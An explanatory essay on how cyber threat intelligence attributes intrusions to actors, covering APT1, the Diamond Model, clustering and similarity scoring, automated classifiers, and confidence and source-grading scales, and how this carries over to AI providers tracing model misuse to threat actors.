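# Attributing misuse of an AI model to a threat actor: what carries over from cyber threat intelligence

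## What attribution means, in network intrusions and on AI platforms

In computer security, attribution is a reasoned judgement about who is responsible for malicious activity. Intelligence agencies and security companies have made such judgements about network intrusions since at least the late 1990s. Companies that run AI models now make them about customers who use a model to write malicious software, commit fraud or flood social media with propaganda.

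An analyst at a security firm might have malware from two breached companies and want to know whether one actor broke into both. The two programs hide on a machine in much the same way. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), a report by an American security firm on a Chinese espionage group, lists the possibilities in an appendix. Both intrusions may be the work of one person, two people who work together, or two people who know nothing of each other.

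An investigator at an AI company faces the same puzzle when two customer accounts each ask the model for a program that copies saved passwords out of a web browser and sends them to a remote server. Again, this could be one person, two colleagues or two strangers. Attribution is harder here because the same model wrote both programs, so any likeness between them may come from the model rather than the people.

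### The basic vocabulary

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer or network. Malware is software written to do harm there, such as stealing files or keeping a way in open. Much of it needs instructions from an outside computer, called a command-and-control server. Intruders rent these servers or hijack them without the owners noticing, and tend to reuse them to save money and effort. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, therefore count this infrastructure among the valuable clues that connect one operation to another.

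An indicator is an observable trace that an investigator can match across incidents, such as an internet address, a domain name, or a file's hash (a short fingerprint that stays the same as long as the file does). In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary for a general audience, the computer scientist Toby Murray (2025) explains that if a company finds the same tools on its network as in a known campaign, coming from the same attacking computers, it can infer that the campaign hit it too. Mandiant's example of a weak indicator is HTRAN, a relay tool that anybody could download. A custom-built backdoor that nobody has seen elsewhere is much stronger evidence, though usually still not enough alone.

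Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are how an actor works, from its general aims down to particular commands and settings. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a capable actor, often linked to a state, that pursues chosen targets over a long time. For example, APT1 kept its access for an average of 356 days across the 91 victims for which Mandiant could measure it, and in one case for four years and ten months.

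An investigator on an AI platform starts from an account, the registration under which a person or company uses a model. Some customers type into a chat window, while others connect their own software to the model using an API key, a secret string of characters that authorises requests from whoever holds it. The text a user sends is a prompt. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, such as the role the model should play. A coding agent, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, is a model with tools that let it edit files, run commands, look at the results and continue working. Claude Code is mainly used for programming, but Murray points out that it can also automate other work on a computer, including much of the work of an intrusion. Telemetry means the records that a system automatically produces about its use, such as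 login times and network addresses.

### Four questions under one word

People use "attribution" for the answers to four different questions:

- **Linkage:** do these activities, or these accounts, belong to the same actor?
- **Operator:** who is at the keyboard?
- **Organisation:** whom do the operators work for?
- **Sponsor:** who directs or pays for the operation?

An investigator can settle one of these questions and have almost no evidence on another. In the APT1 case, for example, Mandiant answered all four with very different amounts of evidence.

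Mandiant's report had the most evidence on linkage. It tied intrusions at 141 organisations, going back to 2006, to a single group. Over two years, Mandiant also recorded 1,905 logins by the intruders to their own attack servers, more than 97% of them from Shanghai IP addresses and machines set to Simplified Chinese. This evidence reveals a lot about the group but doesn't name anyone in it.

To identify the operators, Mandiant followed three online personas. One of them, "UglyGorilla", had signed his malware. He had also used the same email address for a Chinese military web forum and for a domain that the group used in its attacks, and an account with his nickname on a Chinese developers' site gave the name Wang Dong. A second persona, "DOTA", created dozens of email accounts for phishing (messages that trick people into opening a malicious file or giving up a password). Mandiant watched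 him receive a verification code on a Shanghai mobile number and type it in within seconds. He used the same infrastructure as UglyGorilla, and the firm thought it highly likely that the two knew each other. The linkage was about as firm as it gets, but Mandiant still could not trace DOTA to a real person.

Knowing a person's name does not establish who employs them either. The third persona, "SuperHard", wrote malware that APT1 and other APT groups used, and he had offered online to write malicious programs for money. To identify the organisation behind APT1, Mandiant compared its observations with public Chinese sources on Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The unit's buildings were in the same part of Shanghai as some of APT1's network addresses. It recruited people with English and computer security skills, and a state telecoms company had supplied it with special fibre-optic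 lines. This evidence is strong but circumstantial. Mandiant acknowledged one other possibility, that a different secret organisation with the same resources and mission was operating "right outside of Unit 61398's gates", but considered it unlikely.

In January 2010 the firm wrote that the Chinese government might authorise such intrusions but that nobody could determine the extent of its involvement. Three years later the firm concluded that APT1 acted with the government's full knowledge and cooperation, partly because it thought a state that monitors its internet so closely was unlikely to miss an operation of that size.

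Identifying the responsible organisation comes close to identifying the sponsor when the organisation is a military unit, but not when it is a contractor. *Honing Cyber Attribution* addresses the problem of states that hide their part in an attack by delegating the work to people outside government. Private clients can do the same. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts in several countries that together produced comments about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader. OpenAI connected the accounts in Pakistan to an actor that works for hire, but did not name a client.

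An analyst can answer one of the four questions with confidence without having settled the one before it. Mandiant was surer of DOTA's employer than of DOTA's real name. It also held that the Chinese government knew about the APT groups working from China in general. It counted more than 20 such groups, but its report set out to identify the organisation behind only one.

### A matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan, then both at King's College London, argued that attribution comes in degrees. Much of the debate in 2014 treated it as a technical problem with two outcomes, in which the trail either led to the culprit or ended at a faked address, and they thought this too crude. In their account, investigators work on three levels at once. The tactical level concerns how the intrusion worked. The operational level concerns what the attack was, meaning its overall design and the profile of the attacker.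 The strategic level concerns who did it and why.

Uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from how an intrusion was done to why. They can often work out how the intruders got in from log files and malware samples. Establishing motive takes hypotheses and a fair amount of judgement, and more technical detail does not necessarily help. "Exploit code rarely reveals motivation", as Rid and Buchanan put it. A wider range of sources, which intelligence officers call aperture, does help. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with forensic data from the breached machines. They then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead pictures of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. They could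 attribute the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after adding this material.

Their three levels divide attribution differently from the four questions above. The tactical "how" mostly supplies evidence for linkage, while the strategic "who" combines operator, organisation and sponsor. Rid and Buchanan do, however, separate individuals from organisations. Investigators aim to identify an organisation or a government, but intruders don't show whom they work for, and a careless individual can reveal the connection between a piece of malware and an institution.

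They illustrate this with a 2014 investigation by the security firm CrowdStrike. A researcher started from the handle "cpyy", which turned up in a series of coordinated breaches. Registration data connected the handle to Chen Ping, who had posted photographs online, some in a folder named "office". Details in the photographs led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of another PLA unit, 61486. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several kinds of source agree. They also note that security firms disagree sharply about the value of research into personas, with Kaspersky and FireEye (which had bought Mandiant) among the more sceptical.

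If attribution is a matter of degree, somebody has to decide how much is enough. Rid and Buchanan argue that this depends on the time and resources available, how careful the adversary was, and above all what is at stake. A government will spend far more on tracing an attack that did serious damage than on one that did little. They summarise this as "attribution is what states make of it". They also advise publishing findings in graded language, which analysts formalise as confidence levels.

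Their argument that the skill and resources behind an attack help narrow the list of suspects is now weaker. Their main case is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI models now let individuals run campaigns that used to take a skilled team. Anthropic drew this from cases it chose as the most notable, so it is weak evidence of how common such individuals are, but it is enough to make skill alone an unreliable basis for attribution. The Stuxnet argument holds up better than most because it also relied on the attackers' access to Iranian-type centrifuges for testing, which a model does not supply.

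### From APT1 to regular provider reports

Mandiant's February 2013 report became a model for public attribution by companies. Researchers had hinted at Chinese actors for years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* called the new report unusually direct in pointing at China's military, and also included China's reply that the report was "groundless". Mandiant used only unclassified material, explained its reasoning and released more than 3,000 indicators so that other companies could search their own networks for the same intruders. When the US government indicted five members of the same unit 15 months later, Rid and Buchanan found the indictment less forensically detailed than Mandiant's report. Mandiant expected that publishing would lead the group to change its techniques and become harder to follow. According to figures that Rid and Buchanan cite, the group's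 activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level until nearly 160 days after the exposure.

The AI equivalent came on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI published a joint disclosure in two parts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts associated with five actors. Most of their requests were modest: translation, debugging, simple scripts, text for phishing emails, and background reading on satellites and radar. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiled the actors and attributed them with varying specificity. Microsoft linked Forest Blizzard to GRU Unit 26165, part of Russian military intelligence, and assessed that Crimson Sandstorm was connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It described Emerald Sleet only as North Korean, and Charcoal Typhoon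 and Salmon Typhoon only as affiliated with the Chinese state.

At the time of that disclosure, Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors and already knew infrastructure that these five used. It collected activity from that infrastructure and shared it with OpenAI, which could then look for abuse on its own platform. The two companies therefore started from known actors rather than working from suspicious prompts to a government. The hard part of the attribution had been done in earlier work on network intrusions, and the new step was linking a known actor to some accounts. As a precedent, the disclosure shows that providers can use conventional threat intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have named the same five from account records alone.

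Providers have since published such reports regularly. OpenAI followed in May 2024 with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and was still publishing case studies two years after the first disclosure. Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025 and a much longer one in September 2026. In that report, it gives the actors it has observed numbered labels as "Generative Threat Groups" (GTGs). Providers publish only a small part of the cases they handle. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

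Outsiders have found these reports harder to check than Mandiant's. Anthropic's November 2025 report blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a largely automated espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Murray objected that the report contained no indicators, so defenders could not tell whether they were among the victims. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic partly addressed this objection by naming the malware and providing indicators for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage case. These help defenders recognise the intrusions, but the provider keeps the prompts and account records that tie them to particular customers.

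## How analysts group intrusions and promote a group to a named actor

Security companies seldom identify a person or an agency. Most of their attribution work is deciding whether one set of servers, files and break-ins belongs with another. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023), an account of Mandiant's practice, treats this clustering as the evidence base for everything that follows, including any claim about a sponsor.

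Companies group intrusions in broadly similar ways. Analysts record each intrusion in a standard form, look for overlaps with earlier ones, and keep related activity under a provisional label. Most of these labels stay provisional. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) reports that FireEye, then Mandiant's owner, had 50 named groups and thousands of unattributed clusters.

### The Diamond Model

The standard way to group intrusions comes from *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), which breaks an intrusion into events, each a single step such as sending a malicious email or copying out files. In every event, an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure against a victim, and these four features form the corners of the diamond.

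Analysts usually start with the adversary corner empty. They fill in what the evidence supports, give each entry a confidence value, and use the blanks as a list of what to look for. They also record the time, the result and the phase of the intrusion.

Caltagirone and colleagues divide the adversary into an operator, who carries out the intrusion, and a customer, who benefits from it. One customer can direct several operators with different tools against the same victim, so a change of tools doesn't prove that the customer has changed. They also separate infrastructure that the adversary owns from infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary, who may not know the adversary is using it. Victims mostly see the second type. In one of their examples, an intruder takes over a network administrator's computer at a company called Gadgets Inc. An executive at a research company then receives a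 malicious email from the administrator's address, so the administrator's computer is the victim in the first event and infrastructure in the second.

A pivot is a move from a known item to an unknown one. Suppose an employee at a shipping company reports an email with a link to a fake login page.

1. The fake page's domain is infrastructure. The analyst looks up the IP address behind it.
2. Historical records of which domains pointed to which addresses show a second domain at the same address. Somebody registered both domains in the same week under the same made-up name.
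3. The analyst searches a malware collection and finds a program that contacts the second domain for instructions. This is a move from infrastructure to capability.
4. The analyst takes the program apart and learns that it stores stolen files in a folder with a misspelled name.
5. A search of other customers' networks finds the same folder on a computer at an engineering firm that never received the email. The analyst has found a second victim.

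The analyst has now filled in three corners but still doesn't know who the adversary is. The chain is also no more reliable than its weakest step, which here is the second, because a hosting company may put hundreds of unrelated websites at one address. If the two domains had only the address in common, the engineering firm could easily be another adversary's victim. The registration details help even though the name is false, because an adversary who reuses the same false details gives analysts a persona to follow.

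Caltagirone and colleagues cite an investigation that used this kind of pivot. A team called Command Five started from the domains that a piece of malware contacted, looked up who had registered them, and found many other domains with the same registrant. The intruders had not used some of these in the attack, so defenders could block them in advance.

Before grouping such chains, an analyst has to decide what the groups are for, because the features that best reveal a common operator may not be the ones that best reveal a common malware author. The analyst then picks the features, gives each a weight between 0 and 1, and groups events by similarity, leaving out any that fit no group. New events join the most similar group if the match is close enough.

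The main danger is that one misgrouped intrusion leads to others. If an analyst groups the intrusions of two unrelated actors because both used the same public tool, the analyst will judge the next intrusion against the combined record, and the error grows. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore expect analysts to re-examine their groups periodically and redraw them where necessary.

### Unit 42's three levels

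The Diamond Model does not specify how similar intrusions must be for analysts to group them. In July 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an Attribution Framework that sets rules for its own analysts.

The lowest level is the activity cluster. Unit 42 usually requires at least two related events to form one, though it sometimes accepts a single event. Events can be related because they share indicators, show similar TTPs, target the same organisation or industry, or happen close together in time. The analyst must record why the connection looks like more than coincidence. For example, one bank might receive a phishing email with a malicious file, another might report an infection by a file with the same hash, and a blog post might connect that hash to a suspected phishing campaign. These links are enough to form a cluster, even if nobody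 knows yet who is behind the activity or how the whole attack worked. The cluster gets a label such as CL-STA-0001, in which STA marks a suspected state motive. Other tags mark crime, a mixture of the two, or an unknown motive.

The next level is the temporary threat group, at which Unit 42 is confident that a single actor is responsible, even if it doesn't know who. Its analysts watch the activity for at least six months to avoid grouping unrelated, opportunistic attacks. They map it to the Diamond Model and examine finer details than before, such as particular commands, tool settings, the structure of the malware's code, and patterns in how the actor registers domains. They also consider how methods change over time. Gradual change fits one actor improving its technique, while a sudden switch of tools or targets may mean that a second actor is involved, which analysts must investigate before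 they promote the cluster.

Before naming an actor, Unit 42 requires high confidence, strong evidence from several reliable sources, and multiple tracked items on each of the four corners. Its analysts must also understand the group's motive and have seen it operate across several campaigns. They grade each item's source and credibility, and a review board from several research teams then checks the findings. In an earlier account of the process, Unit 42 ruled out moving a cluster straight to a formal name. In its example, analysts built a cluster, CL-UNK-0042, from intrusions at American medical facilities. They later found that it shared phishing servers, control servers and malware, some of it custom-made, with a second cluster. They could then track the two as a single temporary group.

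Unit 42 observes a cluster for six months by default, but it can shorten or extend that period. It may promote a cluster early if a major incident produces enough forensic evidence about an unknown actor and that evidence covers several corners of the Diamond Model. If data is still scarce after a long wait, the analysts keep observing.

In practice it can take far longer. In 2015, Unit 42 described a malware family called Bookworm and its use against the Thai government. In 2023 it assigned that activity to a cluster and linked it to an actor it calls Stately Taurus. It did not fully link the malware to the actor until 2025, after noticing that a Bookworm variant used some of the same infrastructure.

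Other companies work similarly. TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, tracks early clusters under temporary "SHADOW" names and also has a review board approve the final ones, according to Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework*. Neither company reports how often a group that passed its checks later turned out to be two actors. The rules make analysts more likely to reach the same decision, but it's hard to know how often that decision is right.

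### Mandiant's uncategorised groups

Mandiant, now part of Google, calls its provisional groups "uncategorised", or UNC. Berninger describes a UNC group as a set of actions, infrastructure and malware with direct links between them. This threshold is stricter than Unit 42's, because two attacks on the same industry with similar techniques would not meet it. A UNC group can merge into an existing group once analysts prove the link. It can also graduate to a new name, but only when analysts understand how it operates in each phase of an attack and have associated it with a state-aligned programme or a criminal operation. Graduation therefore requires analysts to identify the organisation or sponsor at least partly, as well as to link the activity.

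Keeping groups separate lets Mandiant publish early. In 2020, intruders got into many organisations through software made by SolarWinds. Mandiant soon released technical findings about the actor under the label UNC2452, so defenders could use them many months before Mandiant merged UNC2452 with APT29, a Russian group.

Analysts don't always merge clusters, even when they strongly suspect a match. Mandiant suspected "with high confidence" that UNC2970 was the same as UNC577, a North Korean cluster active since at least 2013, but still reported on UNC2970 under its own number. UNC577 is believed to share code and complete malware tools with other North Korean actors, which helps to explain the caution. Mandiant also kept several other clusters separate although it suspected a common Russian threat behind them.

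*Suspected Attribution*, a page of Google Threat Intelligence's product documentation, describes how customers see these links. Google marks a link as confirmed, suspected or possible, and customers choose which grades to include when they look up a group. A link based on a single overlap or on similar general techniques might be marked only "possible".

I think there are good reasons to separate first and merge later.

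If analysts track one actor under two labels, they duplicate work and may miss a warning. Wrongly merging two actors is harder to undo, because analysts then compare every new intrusion with a mixed record. But Collier and Ronis caution that if the bar for merging is too high, defenders learn of the connection too late to act on it.

### Scoring similarity

No analyst can remember thousands of clusters. Until 2018, FireEye's top experts compared UNC groups entirely by hand, a company employee told Forbes (2020). Berninger describes the scoring method FireEye began using in December 2018 to suggest pairs for closer review.

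The method treats each group as a document with sections on malware, infrastructure, communication methods and so on. Within a section, a feature's score is its share of the group's records multiplied by its rarity. Rarity is ln(N/n), where N is the total number of groups and n is the number that use the feature. A feature that every group uses scores zero, since ln(1) = 0.

This invented example assumes 1,000 groups on file. Each group's cells show the feature's share of that group's malware records, followed by the weighted value.

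| Feature | Groups that use it | Rarity | New cluster | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public password-stealing tool | 500 | 0.69 | 80%, 0.55 | 60%, 0.42 | 80%, 0.55 |
| Private loader | 5 | 5.30 | 20%, 1.06 | 20%, 1.06 | 0 |
| Malware kit sold on forums | 200 | 1.61 | 0 | 20%, 0.32 | 20%, 0.32 |

Each group's three values form a vector, which can be drawn as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching values, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. With values like these, a score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. The new cluster scores 1.35 / (1.20 × 1.18), or about 0.96, with Group B and about 0.40 with Group C.

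Without the rarity weights, the two comparisons would be nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.94, because the public tool dominates all three records. The weights make the private loader count for more. The comparison depends only on each vector's direction, so a cluster with ten records can match a group with a thousand.

The company then had to combine the sections into one score. A simple average gave server locations as much influence as malware, which seemed wrong to the analysts, but they couldn't agree on weights free of personal bias. They also had too few properly compared pairs to learn the weights from. So they drew random samples from well-documented groups and treated each sample as a fake cluster. They labeled a pair of samples a match if both came from the same group and a non-match otherwise, then used a regression to find the weights that best separated matches from non-matches.

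Berninger reports that the model helped discover or justify dozens of mergers, and lists weaknesses such as inconsistent data entry and the use of recording dates in place of activity dates. The fake clusters also inherit every past grouping decision, so if analysts had wrongly combined two actors, the model would learn to treat them as one. Two random samples from the same file are also probably more alike than two real intrusions by the same people three years apart. The score helps analysts decide what to examine next, but it isn't the probability that two groups are the same.

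### Which overlaps count

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) measured how distinctive groups are, using two public databases. ATT&CK, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of intruders' techniques, and Malpedia is a larger reference work on malware. Only 34% of the groups in ATT&CK had at least one technique that no other group used. Dozens of groups send malicious attachments, and 46 have used Mimikatz, a public tool for stealing passwords.

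Matches on common techniques can make unrelated groups look alike. TA459 and APT12 each had five techniques on record and shared three, which made them one of the most similar pairs in ATT&CK. All three were common, and they included sending malicious attachments and getting the user to open a malicious file. Those two tend to appear together because the attachment is usually the file the user opens, so an analyst who counts them as separate matches is counting much the same evidence twice.

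Software was more distinctive, with 73% of ATT&CK groups using some that the databases tied to no other group. After Saha and colleagues combined both databases and added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from threat reports, 64% of 807 groups still had no unique behaviour. However, nearly half of the 807 had no recorded behaviour at all. Of the 418 with at least some, 291, or about 70%, had something unique. Thin records can also make a behaviour look unique when it isn't. ATT&CK linked network denial of service, a common form of attack, only to APT28, but other groups have very likely used it.

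An intrusion's techniques may closely match those of more than one suspect. Malpedia's *UNC3524* entry notes overlaps with both APT28 and APT29, two separate Russian groups. Published techniques are also easy to copy. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave AI agents the public profiles of five known groups, and 55–80% of the techniques the agents used in successful attacks matched the assigned profile. Some of that match must come from techniques that nearly everyone uses. Skilled intruders may also grow more alike without copying anyone. *ARCANE* (2026) found that they converge on the same precautions, such as the anonymity network Tor, frequent changes of tools and false language settings.

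Infrastructure varies widely in its value as evidence. An IP address is weak evidence because many customers may share it or rent it one after another. It is much stronger evidence if the intruders wrote it into their malware and the malware is actively communicating with it. A non-standard server configuration that appears in several intrusions is better evidence than a common hosting company.

Private code is among the strongest evidence, but related groups sometimes share it. Saha and colleagues cite reports that several Chinese groups use ShadowPad, a backdoor that is not publicly available. Shared code like this links an intrusion to a set of related groups, and analysts need other evidence to identify which one was responsible.

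Repeated mistakes can help link intrusions to the same operator. Unit 42 looks for typing errors in commands, a developer's nickname left in a file, and servers left open to the public. A single typo is weak evidence, but if someone typed the command by hand each time, a shared toolkit can't easily explain the same odd typo in three intrusions. Adversaries can plant mistakes, so analysts still want other kinds of evidence to agree.

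### Automated attribution

Researchers have tried for years to automate the matching. *ADAPT it!* (Saha, Blasco and colleagues, 2024), for example, clustered 6,134 malicious files from 92 groups. Scores in this field are often high, but many of the tests are easier than the real task.

Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, show how much easier attribution is when the group responsible is one the classifier was trained on. They trained a classifier on malware from 12 groups and tested it on other samples from the same 12. Its precision, the share of its attributions that were correct, was 91%. When they removed one group at a time from the training data but kept it in the test, precision fell to 78% on average.

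A classifier that must always choose a known group gets every sample from an unknown group wrong, so the fall is unavoidable. The worst result, 54%, came from removing the Gorgon Group, which supplied more than a quarter of the samples. The classifier assigned many of these to APT28 or APT29. Analysts suspect the Gorgon Group works from Pakistan and the other two from Russia, so a defender who relied on the classifier would have blamed the wrong country.

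Williams and colleagues address this problem by letting the software abstain. They trained separate classifiers to recognise each group, ranked them by reliability, and gave a sample the name of the first group whose classifier accepted it. If none accepted it, the software abstained. On the 12 known groups, the strictest version made 87% fewer wrong attributions than the ordinary classifier and 14% fewer correct ones. When one group was left out of training, it abstained on an average of 88% of that group's samples, but on only 53% when the missing group was the Gorgon Group.

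The paper's hardest test used 72 groups, only 12 of which were in the training data. The paper reports that 87% of the test samples came from the other 60 groups and that the system abstained on 94% of these, with 92% precision. At those rates, if the system were given 1,000 samples, 870 would come from unknown groups, and about 52 of those would get a wrong name. The system would name about 91 of the 130 samples from known groups, so more than a third of all the names would be wrong. The 92% can therefore hold only for samples from known groups, which is how the paper's introduction words it. Abstention helps a great deal, but even a small error rate on unknown groups produces many wrong names when most samples come from those groups.

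Classifiers are likely to do worse in the field for other reasons too. New groups have few samples to learn from, and some malware has nothing distinctive in it. Williams and colleagues split their first dataset by group, not by date, so versions of one program from one campaign could end up in both the training and test sets. The labels used as correct answers are analysts' earlier attributions, and a classifier can learn any errors in them. An estimated 96.4% of the group labels are correct in *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a dataset whose makers worked to reconcile groups' aliases.

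Language models have been tried on the same problem using descriptions of attacks.

*AURA* (2025) tested four models, of which GPT-4o named the right group out of more than 150 in 63% of cases. All four did much better at naming the country. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Why names do not match

Different companies often have different names for what seems to be one actor. Some of these differences are only branding, and a conversion table can resolve them. In July 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* replaced two sets of names used within Google. The group that Mandiant called APT28 and another Google team called FROZENLAKE became LAKE RELIC, where RELIC stands for Russia. Early clusters keep their UNC numbers.

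The harder problem is that two companies' groups may contain different intrusions. Suppose one company investigates break-ins at three banks and attributes them to a single actor. Another company sees the break-ins at two of those banks and one at a ministry, and groups these three together. Neither company can equate its group with the other's without accepting a judgement about a break-in it never examined. Google Threat Intelligence Group says direct comparisons are rarely possible because no two organisations see exactly the same activity.

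Companies also describe the same activity differently. Recorded Future (2020) tried to compare the SolarWinds intruders with APT29 and APT41 by their techniques. FireEye had listed seven techniques and ten sub-techniques for the intruders, while Microsoft had listed four techniques and six sub-techniques. A comparison with APT29 would depend partly on which company's report the analyst used.

Careless matching of names makes this worse. Collier and Ronis give the example of "Winnti", a label that lost most of its meaning as different organisations applied it to different clusters. Researchers who combine databases run the same risk. Saha and colleagues merged any two entries that shared a name or alias. This is practical for 807 groups, but one wrong alias can merge two separate actors.

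Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike launched a shared glossary of actor names in June 2025 to reduce the confusion. It can help readers find reports on roughly the same actor, but it doesn't remove the differences in what each company has seen. The name matters less for much everyday defence. The practitioners Saha (2025) interviewed for *Advanced Persistent Threats Attribution* put understanding an intruder's TTPs ahead of identifying the group.

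## What a confidence level says and how it is reached

Security companies usually grade an attribution as low, moderate or high confidence. Unit 42, for example, names an actor only at high confidence. Analysts judge how likely a claim is to be true and, separately, how well founded that estimate is. The grade describes the second judgement, though it is easily mistaken for a probability.

Suppose someone has broken into a foreign ministry's network. Analysts traced seven of the last ten break-ins at ministries in the region to Group A, and they know nothing else about the new one yet. Group A is likely responsible, with a probability of about 70%. But the analyst should have low confidence in that estimate, because it rests on ten old cases and the ministry's server logs, due next week, could move it to 10% or 95%.

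In a second break-in, the analyst has already studied the logs, the malware and the servers. All the evidence fits two groups that share tools, and one of them uses this combination of tools rather more often than the other. The estimate is again 70%, but the analyst can have high confidence in it because there is little left to collect that could change it.

### The American standard

Most of this vocabulary comes from government intelligence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms, both tied to the same percentages.

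| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

There is no such table for confidence. ODNI says confidence may be based on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts should also explain what makes them uncertain, state any assumption their argument depends on, and describe what new information would change their minds.

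Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For the ministry, they might write: "Group A probably carried out the intrusion. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on the group's past activity and nobody has yet examined the servers."

The two scales are separate but not fully independent. A paper from the US National Intelligence University, written around 2019 and released in 2024, illustrates this with two fictional countries. An analyst can sensibly judge, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain with low confidence, because poor evidence can't justify an estimate of 97%, which leaves almost no room for error.

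The same paper describes a history of confusion over confidence levels. A badly wrong 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used them without explaining them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly, but the directive that followed in 2007 never defined the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, based mainly on the quality of sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers complained about sentences that mixed likelihood with confidence, which led to the rule that keeps them apart. According to the National Intelligence University, the confusion continued after 2015, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

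Even official estimates sometimes give a confidence level without a likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* cites a US estimate that expressed high confidence that Iran could not produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. A reader could take this to mean a 95% chance, or a 70% chance based on excellent evidence.

Attribution reports have the same problem. Mandiant suspected "with high confidence" that two North Korean clusters were the same but still tracked them separately, and the phrase doesn't show how probable Mandiant thought the match was. Unit 42 follows the American vocabulary but gives only a single confidence assessment, so one word has to cover both how probable an attribution is and how much confidence Unit 42 has in that judgement.

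Intelligence analysts don't always use the official scale either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the scale. Analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" without the percentages. The former analyst proposes four broad bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Wider bands would probably cause fewer arguments over wording, but they would also hide real differences, such as the one between a 60% chance and an 85% chance, which may call for different decisions.

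### Grading sources and information separately

An attribution rests on many pieces of information, and some deserve more trust than others. Many analysts grade them with the Admiralty System, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. Each item gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. This table follows Unit 42's version.

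| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with what else is known |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true: reasonably logical and agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible but not logical, with nothing else on the subject |
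| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable: not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | No basis for judging |

Any letter can go with any number, not just the one in its row. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't tell, so they aren't the worst grades. A new informant with no track record gets an F.

Unit 42 gives routine material default grades, which its analysts can change. Its own telemetry starts at A. Analysts lower that grade if they find evidence that someone may have interfered with logging or bypassed defences in a way that affected the records. For example, if an intruder had administrator rights and two hours of entries are missing, the remaining entries deserve less trust. An IP address, which is weak evidence by itself, starts at 4 for credibility. An item graded A2 counts much more towards the final attribution than one graded C3.

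A log can deserve its A for reliability and still contain false information. Suppose an intruder logs in to a company's webmail from a laptop that reports Moscow time. The mail server records this correctly, and nobody tampers with the log. But the intruder lives elsewhere and changed the laptop's clock the day before, so the laptop is not in Moscow. The attribution depends on the laptop's location, so an analyst should give the claim that it was in Moscow a 3 or 4 for credibility until other evidence supports it, however reliable the log is. An honest informant may likewise repeat someone else's lie unknowingly.

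People struggle to assign the two grades independently. They mostly choose matching pairs such as B2 or C3, which suggests that they judge the information by their opinion of its source.

### How readers interpret the grades

People who read the grades don't interpret them consistently. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested US Army captains on two tasks. In the first, they compared reports about two camps with different grades, such as A3 and C1, and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the second, they assigned a probability to each combination of grades. A captain who chose the camp with the A3 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the two answers contradicted each other or the captain gave both grades the same probability, and the vast majority of captains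 were inconsistent at least some of the time.

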